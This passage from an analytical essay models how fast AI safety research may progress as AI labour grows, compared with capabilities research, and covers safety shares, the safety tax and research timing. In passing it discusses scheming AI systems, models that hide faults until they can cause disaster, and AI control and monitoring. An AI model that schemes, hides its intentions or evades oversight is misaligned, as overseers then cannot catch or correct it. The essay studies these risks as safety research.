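The person-year figures are uncertain. Two chatbots that counted the same kind of safety work gave ranges of 5,300–8,700 and 12,000–26,000, and Roger could not find out why they differed. The Apollo figure also covers all the engineering, while the steam figure covers only safety, which exaggerates the gap between them. Boiler inspection, which is not research, makes up 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of the steam total, and the remaining estimates add up to only 2,600 to 9,500. On that count, AI safety has probably taken more research than steam engine safety ever did, which strengthens Roger's conclusion that AI safety is harder.

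The percentages are estimates of effort more than of progress. If 10,000 person-years are 10 to 20 percent of the work, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000, and total effort must double another 2.3 to 3.3 times to finish it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* scales the percentages with total effort. At 20 percent growth a year, total effort is 2.5 times as large after five years, so 10 percent becomes 25 and 20 percent becomes 50. This works for the share of a fixed amount of work, but it doesn't forecast safety under the logarithmic model, where a 2.5-fold rise in effort is 1.3 doublings and adds the same 1.3 · k whatever the starting percentage.

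The comparison is more useful as a range of possible difficulty. If someone is sure that alignment takes between 15,000 and 3.5 million person-years, and thinks each doubling in that range is equally likely to contain the true figure, then each doubling of work within the range adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of success. This is more than Cotton-Barratt's rough test for problems of unknown difficulty allows, because the range covers only 2.4 orders of magnitude. Roger himself cannot rule out that alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough like the one P versus NP seems to need, and that possibility would lower the 13 points.

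To support his estimate of progress, he also crosses some dangers off a well-known list that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2022, in effect counting known problems that have been solved. But several of these problems went away because language models learn from human text and so pick up human concepts and values as facts about the world. Researchers once worried that an AI would not understand what people want, and developers removed most of that worry unintentionally. Crediting this change to safety research would overstate k in the returns curve.

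### A young field with a moving target

If early problems are easy, safety research may still be in the phase of better-than-logarithmic returns that Wagner-Döbler found in young disciplines. Some evidence supports this. Roger, who has worked on AI control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy), describes the ideas tested in that field as mostly easy to find and often successful. In Chen's experiment, agents that had to propose ideas an AI judge found surprising did at least as well on the main score as unrestricted agents, on both faults where the researchers tested this requirement. This suggests that there were still good ideas nobody had tried.

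But AI labour could use up an early advantage very quickly. A hundredfold rise in effort might take the field through its entire early stage in a year or two. The agents also drew on a narrow set of ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one approach published in 2023. When the experimenters gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. Agents that exploit the existing literature this thoroughly will get good returns until its ideas run out, and it is unclear how well they can come up with new ones.

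Safety research also differs from ordinary science because its object of study keeps changing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that more capable systems have more ways to misbehave, some of them harder to detect, and produce work that is harder for people to evaluate. Old results may therefore lose some of their value. Suppose a field has 1,000 researcher-years of useful work and adds another 1,000, while half of the original work stops being relevant. Its useful stock is then 1,500, a gain of about 0.6 doublings instead of one. To gain a full doubling, it would have to add 1,500.

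How much value is lost depends on how well methods carry over from one system to the next. The evidence so far is moderately encouraging. Chen's methods still worked on larger models. Separately, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the audit covered only the ten known faults, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The gap in capability between the two models was also small, at two points on Epoch's index. Changes in AI systems can also make safety research easier, as happened when language models turned out to understand human values.

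### Work that has to happen in order

The logarithmic model counts a thousand people working for one year the same as ten people working for a hundred. That fails if some steps cannot start until others finish. Suppose alignment needs another 5,000 researcher-years. Of these, 4,500 are experiments that any number of people can divide among themselves. The other 500 go to three conceptual advances, each of which takes a small group eight years and depends on the one before. The experiments take nine years with 500 researchers and less than one with 5,000, but the conceptual work takes 24 years in both cases. A forecaster who looked only at total effort would think the larger group had finished 90 percent of the job after one year, although more than 20 years of conceptual work would remain.

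Conceptual work is the most likely to have this structure. Physicists may need a flawed theory before they can see what is wrong with it, and a new generation may have to grow up with the flawed version. Bowkis and colleagues recall that physicists widely accepted the ether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to give it up. Doubling the number of physicists would not obviously have halved the 18 years between the experiments and the theory.

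AI could weaken this objection by making each step faster instead of adding more people to it. If a group of AI systems could do eight years of human thinking in one, the three advances would take three years. This is another reason speed and number of copies are not interchangeable. Speed helps less if a step must wait for something outside the researchers' control, such as a long training run or the arrival of a system capable enough to show the behaviour being studied. It also helps only if AI can do conceptual work well, which Chen's experiment did not test. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the remaining work is sequential. If only a small part is, the logarithmic model may hold for a long time before the bottleneck matters.

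### Results that are hard to check

Another difficulty is telling which results are good. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work mainly by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can do little more than think about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Capabilities research includes a lot of the first kind. Much alignment research is normal science, but some of it is conceptual.

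Returns to safety research could be worse than returns to capabilities research, especially when AI does the work, because mistakes in safety research can be harder to notice. A developer who tries a bad idea for making a model faster sees at once that the model is no faster. A safety researcher who makes a subtle mistake may publish it, and others may build on it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this can happen even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most fields, but an error in alignment research might not be discovered until a dangerous system has been released.

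More studies may not help much if they share the same weaknesses. AI researchers with the same training are likely to make similar mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will count these researchers' results as independent.

Suppose many studies estimate the same risk with equal precision, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2. Ten studies reduce the uncertainty as much as 3.6 independent ones would, and 100 studies as much as 4.8. However many studies are done, they can't reduce it more than five independent ones would. After the first few dozen studies, each doubling adds almost nothing to what people know about the risk, so returns are far worse than logarithmic.

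Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks people can automate the checkable part of alignment research first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on how to detect deception, or on whether a model that does well on easy tasks can be trusted on hard ones. In the example above, new kinds of evidence that brought the correlation down from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the ceiling from 5 independent studies to 20. He also notes that capabilities research and other sciences also have evaluation problems, so companies have commercial reasons to solve them. But he acknowledges that the solutions may come too late for alignment, where mistakes could also do more harm.

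The two positions differ mainly over whether success on checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues consider this an open research problem, because people cannot directly observe whether the success has carried over. Until someone solves it, a curve fitted to checkable results such as Chen's will probably be too optimistic for safety research as a whole.

### Safety as a by-product

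Capabilities research also makes some systems safer, which makes it hard to match safety results with the effort spent on safety research. Product teams, for example, work on sycophancy and reward hacking for commercial reasons. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also cites prompting models to reason step by step, which made them more capable and later let researchers monitor their reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

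Suppose a measure of safety rises by 10 units while safety effort doubles four times, and 4 of those units come from capabilities research. An analyst who credits all 10 units to safety research estimates k at 2.5 units per doubling, when the true value is 1.5. The error would matter most in a forecast where AI labour multiplies safety research alone, since the safety gains from capabilities research would not grow with it. If AI labour speeds up both fields, those gains grow too, and the forecast would be closer to the truth, though it would still wrongly credit them to safety research.

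The safety gains that come as a by-product of building more capable systems may not extend very far. As Ren and colleagues note, more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but can do more harm when someone deliberately misuses them. Commercial pressure is also most effective at getting companies to fix faults that customers notice. A model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something disastrous would satisfy its customers until then, so dedicated safety researchers would have to find that fault without much help from product teams.

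## Forecasting safety progress from growth in effort

A starting flow, a starting stock and a growth rate are enough to forecast how many times effort will double. Forecasting how much safer AI systems will become also requires k, which is still unknown for safety research.

The illustration in this section starts at 600 researcher-years per year, close to McAleese's technical headcount for 2025, and assumes that this rate has doubled every three years. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes similar growth, from about 100 full-time researchers working on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, in 2018, to six times as many by 2025. At that rate, the number doubled about every 2.7 years. The 2025 figure may come from McAleese's count, in which case it is not independent support.

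### One illustration

If annual research effort F has doubled every d years for a long time, the accumulated stock of research is F · d / ln 2. With F at 600 researcher-years per year and a doubling time of three years, the stock is about 2,600 researcher-years. If growth continues at this pace, the stock will grow by 0.67 doublings in the next two years.

Now suppose AI labour makes the combined flow double every six months. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about that often between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and calls this a fast case. After t years, the number of times the stock has doubled is

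log₂(1 + (4^t − 1)/6)

The 4 is the yearly growth of the flow, and the 6 is the old doubling time divided by the new one.

| Years from now | Flow per year | Stock | Doublings of the flow | Doublings of the stock | Doublings of the stock at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 2,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 3,900 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 9,600 | 9,100 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 38,400 | 29,900 | 6 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
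| 4 | 153,600 | 113,000 | 8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Using the flow in the formula would predict four doublings in two years, while using the stock predicts 1.8. Flow and stock double at the same pace only when growth is steady, and here growth has just sped up. The gap between the two forecasts can never exceed log₂(6), or about 2.6 doublings, so the stock forecast lags the flow forecast by at most 15 or 16 months.

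Progress can also be measured in years at the old pace, without knowing k. One doubling used to take three years, so 1.8 doublings equal about 5.4 years of progress at that pace, and the 3.5 doublings in the three-year forecast equal about 10.6 years.

Cotton-Barratt's box model converts the doublings of effort into probabilities of success. Suppose the safety problem is solvable and its difficulty lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each doubling equally likely. If 2,600 researcher-years have not been enough, each further doubling has a 12 percent chance of solving it. With the AI labour, the chance of success is then 21 percent within two years and 41 percent within three. Without it, the chance within two years is 8 percent. These probabilities depend heavily on the upper limit on difficulty, which is a guess.

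In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), keeping the risk of catastrophe near 1 percent a month requires safety knowledge to cut the final model's hazard about 57-fold, or by 5.8 halvings, and development can take at most 30 months. If each doubling of effort halved the hazard, which is an arbitrary assumption, the field in the illustration would achieve 2.6 halvings in that time. It would need 4.2 years to achieve all 5.8, or more than 17 years at the old pace.

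### How errors pass through the forecast

If people's own work keeps growing at the old pace, AI systems do about 5,000 of the 6,500 researcher-years that the field adds in the first two years. If the forecaster gave AI labour twice the weight it deserved, the true figure is 2,500, and the stock doubles 1.35 times instead of 1.8. After three years it has doubled 2.8 times instead of 3.5. The error grows as AI labour makes up more of the total, but it never reaches one doubling, because halving one part of a sum leaves more than half the sum. If human and AI labour combine as an equal-share product, the error is at most half a doubling.

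An error in the growth rate has no such limit. The table shows how many times the stock doubles if the flow grows at different rates, starting today.

| Time for the flow to double | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (the old pace) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 5.9 | 11.8 |

Assuming a doubling time of six months when the true one is a year makes the forecast too high by 0.8 doublings after two years and 3.9 after five. A wrong weight can also cause an error in growth if the correct weight changes over time. Suppose a forecaster counts AI copies, which double every six months, but overlooks that the quality of each copy's work doubles every year. AI labour is actually doubling every four months, so the forecast becomes increasingly too low. Knowing how fast the weight is changing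 therefore matters more than getting today's weight exactly right.

The starting stock of researcher-years matters less. Adding up McAleese's list year by year gives 3,500 instead of 2,600, which lowers the two-year forecast from 1.8 doublings to 1.5.

Crowding could matter much more. The forecast treats 9,600 researcher-years in one year as equal to 16 years of work by 600 people, which ignores duplicated work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers AI systems that replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply cognitive labour by 900, but Forethought's median estimate is that software progress would be only 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. The evidence includes a survey of five researchers. They gave a geometric mean of 5 times when asked directly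 how much faster AI progress as a whole would be, and 14 times when asked about each source of acceleration separately.

If 900 times the labour speeds up progress 8-fold, the pace of progress is proportional to roughly the 0.3 power of the flow. If the same held for safety research, a 16-fold rise in the flow would speed up progress only about 2.3-fold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Two years would then bring as much progress as 2.8 years at the old pace, instead of 5.4, and three years would bring as much as 5.0, instead of 10.6. Forethought's estimate assumes a fixed stock of chips, so it is probably too pessimistic for safety researchers whose computing power is growing. Even so, this correction changes the forecast more than a twofold error in the weight would.

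### Other curves

Progress may not grow logarithmically with effort. If it does, a thousandfold rise in effort brings about ten equal steps of progress, one for each doubling. Under a square-root law, the same rise makes total output about 32 times as large. If the field has already achieved 98 percent of what is possible, it can gain only the last 2 percent, however much effort rises.

The next table assumes that the first doubling adds one unit of progress under each curve, so that the curves can be compared from the same starting point. In the ceiling column, each further doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total cannot exceed two units.

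| Growth in the stock of effort | Logarithm | Square root | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (two years in the illustration) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 11.5-fold (three years) | 3.5 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 74 | 2.0 |

Over two years the three curves give fairly similar forecasts, and the growth rate of effort matters more than the choice of curve. The forecasts differ greatly once effort has risen a thousandfold, which would take a little over six years if growth continued. A forecaster with only a few doublings of data will therefore have trouble telling which curve applies, even though longer forecasts depend on it.

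A ceiling can also slow progress well before a field reaches it. Forethought models this for AI software by lowering r by a fixed amount with every doubling of efficiency, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If safety research followed the same rule, and k started at one unit per doubling of effort with the ceiling ten units away, a thousandfold rise in effort would bring between six and seven units of progress, compared with ten if k stayed constant. Forethought places the ceiling for AI software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first systems that fully automate AI research, but says this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for safety.

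### Early work against late work

An extra 600 researcher-years adds 0.30 doublings to today's stock of 2,600, and only 0.03 to the 29,900 that the field has after three years. Work done today therefore brings ten times as much immediate progress, but the advantage shrinks as the stock grows. By the end of the third year, the total is 30,500 and the gain is 0.03 doublings whether people did the extra work at the beginning or at the end.

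In an overview of his work on research funding, Cotton-Barratt argues that extra research on a solvable problem mainly brings the solution forward, because somebody would probably have solved it eventually. If the field did a constant 600 researcher-years of work a year, an extra 600 would bring the solution forward by a year. The same extra effort would bring it forward by less than six days if the solution arrived near the end of the third year in the illustration, when the field does 38,400 researcher-years a year.

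Early work is worth more if the deadline could come sooner. Suppose people are equally likely to need the results in one, two or three years. Extra work done now adds 0.21, 0.09 or 0.03 doublings by those deadlines, an average of 0.11. The same work done in the third year helps only if the deadline comes at the end of that year, so it adds an average of 0.01. Early work is therefore about 11 times as valuable, and nearly two-thirds of its value comes from the one-year case. Cotton-Barratt made the general argument in 2015, adding that many people will be able to prepare for a late deadline but only those working now can prepare for an early one. He suspected that people neglect the early case partly because they hate looking silly, since twenty years of preparing for an early arrival will seem wasted if AI arrives late.

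The best-known argument for waiting comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord argues that people are "nearsighted" about time, so early research may address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach, duplicate work that others would have done anyway, or take far more effort than it would with later tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. If the extra 600 researcher-years count as only 60 if done now, their advantage over late work in the three-deadline example falls from 11-fold to about 1.2-fold.

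When Ord wrote, surveyed experts put the median date for human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. Researchers who expect it within a few years can already study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so the discount for nearsightedness should now be smaller than tenfold. Ord later added Cotton-Barratt's point about early deadlines to the essay and said the effect could be large. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that the whole portfolio of work should reflect this uncertainty.

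Early knowledge also protects before the deadline. In the illustration, if each doubling halves the hazard, extra work done now lowers the hazard by 19 percent at once and by 6 percent after two years, compared with leaving that work until then. Gan finds that safety work should come early relative to customers' use of compute, because knowledge protects against all the hazard that comes after it. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive or if early knowledge loses its value as systems change, but it gives no protection against hazards that come before the research.

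Gan's conclusion differs from those of earlier growth models by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which a society moves resources towards safety as it grows richer. This is partly because learning in Gan's model depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, so researchers learn as much from a 10 percent share today as they would in two years. In the logarithmic model, the same share produces far more research later.

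This difference matters especially for proposals to slow AI development. At year three's rate of research, one extra month adds 3,200 researcher-years, more than the whole stock at the start, and 0.15 doublings. An extra month now adds 50 researcher-years and 0.03 doublings. A month of delay therefore adds about five times as much progress late as early, even though a researcher-year done early is worth at least as much as one done late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from models that include safety progress. In many settings of these models, the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers only the interests of people who already exist or will exist regardless, and warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

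### Reasons early work could count for more

The stock model leaves out three ways in which early research could be worth more than an equal amount of later research. Other research might depend on its being done first, it might guide later work, or it might bring more people and money into the field.

When research steps have to happen in order, only the first has to be early. If the first step needs 20 people and later steps can employ thousands, the need to work in order is a reason to start many lines of research now, but a weaker reason to do most of the work now. Ord also gives this reason for early work, but he was less certain of it than of his others because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. A delay of that length is a small part of a plan that covers decades, but it is most of the time available in the illustration.

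Extra research now could be more valuable for directing later work than for its own results. The field does about 27,300 researcher-years of work over the three years, so if an extra 600 researcher-years now made all of that work 2.2 percent more productive, the indirect gain would equal the direct one. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can use even a very incomplete research agenda to direct research by future AI systems. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement.

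The experimental evidence is mixed. Human ideas did not help the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested, but earlier human research had already given those systems public tests to aim for. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which AI systems take over the easily checked tasks while people decide which numbers are worth improving, design new measures and identify the threats. On this evidence, early research on what to measure is more likely to make later work more productive than early research on methods for faults that already have good tests.

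A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives a broader list of work to do before AI takes over most of the research. It includes oversight methods, conceptual and policy work that AI will be slow to speed up, and problems that a few years of effort could turn into ones that AI can help with. Early work on these problems could be worth more than its share of the total, though it is hard to know in advance which problems can be changed in this way.

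The case for enlarging the field depends on who will do the later work. In the second version of Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, if the total work ever done on a problem rises by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. An extra 600 researcher-years would raise the current total by 23 percent. If that increase persisted, the gain after three years would still be 0.30 doublings, compared with 0.03 from the direct effect alone, but the early work would have to attract another 6,300 researcher-years by then. That seems unlikely when AI systems do most of the research, because the amount they do depends mainly on chips and company decisions. If only the human contribution became 23 percent larger, people would add another 600 researcher-years over the three years, and the total gain would be 0.06 doublings, which is twice the direct effect instead of ten times.

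Recruitment can do better than that over longer periods. Ord suggests an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of later labour. At 20 percent growth a year, though, one hour would take about 25 years to become a hundred, and would reach only 1.7 after three years. Persuading an AI company to give more computing power to safety could work much faster. Ord also warns that a movement that grows too quickly may change its values or collapse.

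Funders can save money for later, which researchers cannot do with their time. Cook and Corlouer calculated in 2022 that funders who wanted AGI to go well should spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital a year, when they were spending at most about 3 percent. The highest rate was for a hard problem with AGI expected around 2030. For an equally hard problem with AGI expected around 2050, the best rate was about 5 or 6 percent. Part of the reason is the S-shaped curve in their model, since funders with limited money may do better to save until they can reach its steep middle.

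Their results also depend on whether funders get a warning. When funders had six months' notice of AGI and 10 percent of their money left, the model's measure of success was 36 percent higher than with no warning. The prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand. In an older model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5 percent a year, even when AGI was expected soon, although its writer says the model is wrong.

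Cheaper AI labour gives funders a new reason to save. If the price of research done by AI falls tenfold in three years, a dollar saved until then will buy ten times as many researcher-years. But the deadline for safety work may come first, and later work cannot replace some early work. A funder could therefore pay people now to develop tests, oversight methods and the first steps of long projects, and save some money for routine experiments that AI systems will soon do more cheaply.

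## Whether safety keeps pace with capabilities

Cheaper AI labour speeds up capabilities research as well as safety research, so a large rise in safety effort does not by itself make the world safer. Safety depends more on how much safety researchers have achieved by the time AI systems reach each new level of capability. If both fields have logarithmic returns and draw on the same pool of effort, a short derivation gives their relative pace.

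### Two fields with one pool of effort

Let R be the accumulated research effort of both fields together, and let s be the safety share. If s has always been the same, then

safety progress = a₁ + k₁ · log₂(s · R)

capabilities progress = a₂ + k₂ · log₂((1 − s) · R)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the first line becomes a₁ + k₁ · log₂(s) + k₁ · log₂(R), and only the last term changes over time. Each time R doubles, safety gains k₁ units and capabilities gain k₂. The ratio of safety's rate of progress to that of capabilities is therefore k₁/k₂, whether safety gets 1 percent of the effort or 50 percent.

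Safety's share of total research effort only sets an offset between safety and capabilities progress. Raising that share from 5 to 10 percent gives safety one extra doubling of effort. Capabilities research drops from 95 to 90 percent of the total and loses log₂(95/90), or 0.08 doublings. The trade is this favourable only because safety's share starts out small. If safety's share rose from 50 to 95 percent, safety would gain 0.9 doublings and capabilities would lose 3.3.

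Raising safety's share of research effort today takes time to have its full effect, because the cumulative total still includes past research done at the lower share. Suppose the share rises from 5 to 10 percent now. When cumulative research effort has doubled, safety will be 0.6 doublings ahead of where it would have been at 5 percent. When cumulative effort has grown tenfold, it will be 0.9 doublings ahead.

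The ratio k₁/k₂ means little without an assumption about how much safety a given capability requires. Suppose each unit of capability requires one unit of safety, k₂ is 1 and k₁ is 0.8. Safety then falls behind by 0.2 units with every doubling of total effort. Doubling safety's share of effort from 5 to 10 percent narrows the gap by almost 0.9 units, but the gap returns to its earlier size after another 4.4 doublings, or a little over two years if effort doubles every six months. Safety's share can therefore matter more than the returns over a year or two, although the returns decide the outcome in the long run.

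### When the result fails

The result depends on returns being logarithmic. With square-root returns, doubling the share would make safety progress 1.4 times as large at every later date, so the gain would grow along with the total.

Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent also has a lasting effect in Gan's model, making learning 1.5 times as fast for as long as the higher share lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same model and defines "takeoff" as the time from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It puts this at 18 months if a laboratory goes at full speed. Over 18 months, the higher share adds nine months' worth of learning. Under the logarithmic model, if total effort doubles every six months, the higher share adds 1.9 doublings, or about eleven months' worth. The two models therefore give similar gains for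 a short takeoff, but they diverge over a longer one because the logarithmic gain can never exceed two doublings.

Limited computing power can slow capabilities research more than safety research. Suppose AI labour rises a hundredfold in both fields, but a fixed stock of chips limits capabilities effort to one doubling. If safety research needs fewer large experiments and its effort doubles five times, safety will advance five times as far for the same k. Capabilities will advance further if chips are plentiful and safety research has to wait for human judgement.

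Safety's share of total effort may also change. If it halves every year while total effort doubles every six months, safety effort doubles once a year instead of twice, and safety progresses at half the speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition encourages companies to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities, which is a reason to expect safety's share to fall. The growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect it to rise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that people in those models value extra consumption less as they get richer but value survival as much as ever, so they move resources towards safety. These models describe societies over decades better than they describe companies in a race that could last months.

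Silva's count of safety papers grew mostly because safety's share of all papers rose. From 6.4 percent, that share can double only three more times, since a fourth doubling would take it past 100 percent.

Finally, each further unit of capability may require more safety than the last, as it would if systems became able to hide their mistakes or intentions. If the requirement in the earlier example rose from one unit to two, safety would fall behind by 1.2 units per doubling instead of 0.2, and no realistic change in the share would offset that for long.

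### An attempt to test a 5 percent share

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to work out whether 5 percent is enough in a comment on *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025). The post defends the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Greenblatt had objected that methods might have changed a lot by then, for instance if a million AI systems somewhat smarter than people had each worked on the problem for 100 years. Another user, habryka, thought companies were very unlikely to get that much work from AI systems without slowing down.

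In reply, Greenblatt imagined a company that never slows down and always spends 5 percent of its resources on preventing an AI takeover, in addition to fixing faults for commercial reasons. He split the problem in two. The company first has to build an AI system that it can safely put in charge of all its safety work. That system and its successors then have to keep later systems safe while 95 percent of resources go to capabilities.

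For the first part, he assumed that such a system arrives after five years. Safety research goes at its normal speed for three years, then about 2.5 times as fast for a year and 4 times as fast for another, for a total of 9.5 years' worth of research. He put the chance of failure at roughly 70 percent if companies divide the safety budget as he expects, and 25 percent if they divide it ideally. The 70 percent combines a 25 percent chance that the system is secretly scheming with a 60 percent chance that the handover fails for other reasons, a figure he later called too pessimistic. These numbers are guesses, but safety's share is 5 percent in both cases, so in his view how companies spend the safety budget matters a great deal.

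The second part is closer to the two-field model. Greenblatt assumed that safety succeeds if more than 100,000 agents at the level of the first trusted system can do the equivalent of 20 years of work, one year after another, before capabilities advance by three standard deviations. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The agents think about 40 times as fast as people, so 20 years of work take half a calendar year.
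2. He gives a 65 percent chance that capabilities advance by three standard deviations within that half year, so safety would probably lose.
3. But better successors arrive along the way. He guesses that systems one standard deviation better work about 3 times as fast, and systems two standard deviations better about 10 times as fast.
4. With their help, safety succeeds as long as the advance takes more than about 0.05 years, or 18 days.
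5. He puts the chance of this going well at about 80 percent.

The fourth step is roughly correct. The agents need 39 days if the advance consists of three equal stages at 1, 3 and 10 times the original speed, or about three weeks if their speed rises smoothly.

Greenblatt called the modelling crude and said he was picking numbers to see how things worked out. The 80 percent figure applies only if the first part succeeds. Multiplying the probabilities of the two parts gives a 24 percent chance of overall success with the budget he expects and 60 percent with an ideal budget. He thought the real situation was mostly more hopeful, partly because companies might slow down or have other plans.

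The estimate of how much work is required is the least reliable number. habryka pointed out that 100,000 agents working for 20 years do only a fiftieth of the work in Greenblatt's original example. Greenblatt replied that a factor of 50 was within his margin of error. That factor is 5.6 doublings, more than a company could gain by raising the safety share from 5 percent to 100. If the agents needed 100 years instead of 20, the shortest safe advance in the smooth version would be more than three months instead of three weeks.

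Raising the share would also help less here than in the logarithmic model. A share of 10 percent would allow twice as many agents, but each would work no faster, and Greenblatt's requirement is for years of sequential work.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, disputed the pessimism of the first part. He argued that by the time AI systems can take over safety research, capabilities research will also involve tasks that are hard to check, so safety should have no special disadvantage if the systems are not scheming. Greenblatt answered that capabilities researchers would still get better feedback, because a scheming system tries to avoid detection. Shah thought many kinds of safety research could progress without studying real schemers. In terms of the two-field model, they disagreed about how far k₁ falls short of what capabilities require.

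Another problem, according to a commenter called elifland, is that the difficulty of safety research is probably related to that of capabilities research. If small experiments and theory teach researchers little about large systems, for example, both fields will progress slowly. Slower capabilities progress would then tend to come with harder alignment.

Suppose the advance in capabilities takes either 1 month or 12, and safety needs either half a month or 6, with each case equally likely. If the two are independent, safety keeps pace in three of the four combinations, or 75 percent of the time. If slow capabilities always come with hard alignment, safety always keeps pace. But if safety needs either 2 months or 24, the same correlation lowers its chance from 25 percent to zero. Correlation therefore moves the estimates of optimists and pessimists further apart. Greenblatt mostly accepted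 that the two were correlated, but gave one reason the relationship might run the other way. If intelligence has a simple core that researchers can find largely by thinking, capabilities could advance quickly while alignment remained hard.

### The safety tax

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of making an AI system safe. According to the forum entry *Alignment tax*, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, such as agreements between companies, and reducing it through better methods.

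*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax, the extra effort needed to make AI safe, as varying with capability. Some problems are "once-and-done", like signal errors, which take little effort to handle now that error-correcting codes exist. Others are ongoing, like computer security, where each change in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Many are a mixture, needing a lot of work at first and a little indefinitely.

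He measures both safety and capability by the total investment behind them, so a 10 percent tax means spending a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities. Every constant tax is then a 45-degree line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a higher tax only moves the line up, which is the offset from the two-field result. The safety that a technology requires can follow a different curve. In the example where k₁ is 0.8 and k₂ is 1, a thousandfold rise in capabilities effort requires a 5,600-fold rise in safety effort, so a tax that started at 5 percent would have to reach 28 percent.

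*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) suggests that the required safety tax on AI rises and then falls, peaking when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would find it hard to gain enough power to cause an existential catastrophe, particularly while companies are watching for it. By the time systems are far smarter than people, researchers and earlier AI systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to align them. In between, AI may have automated some fields of research to a superhuman level but not others, so capabilities research could get far ahead of safety research. The reverse could also happen, but nobody could count on it, so the period would still be dangerous. Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture.

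A peak would make a constant share a poor policy. Suppose a company has spent 100 units on capabilities and 5 on safety, and the required tax will be 20 percent by the time its capabilities spending reaches 200. It will then need to have spent 40 units on safety, so it must add 35 units of safety alongside the next 100 of capabilities. Safety would have to be 35 of every 135 units it spends, or 26 percent, throughout the period. That share would have to be higher if the company started later.

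Cotton-Barratt's reasons for expecting the tax to fall are weaker than his reasons for expecting it to rise. One reason he expects it to fall is that very advanced systems will probably be good at the philosophical questions involved in choosing safe directions. A commenter gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, noting that AI systems do better in subjects with clear right answers. If the commenter is right, the tax could stay high for much longer.

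The tax also includes the cost of running safe systems, which a company may not have to pay on every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, specialised agents only for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If such agents cost ten times as much and do 1 percent of the work, the total cost rises by 9 percent, compared with 900 percent if they did all of it. The approach depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, and it does not reduce the research needed to build the safe agents.

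### Which research AI will speed up first

Both the share and the returns would matter less for a time if AI transformed one field years before the other. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. Jan Wehner attempted a more detailed comparison by asking in what order ten research areas would speed up tenfold.

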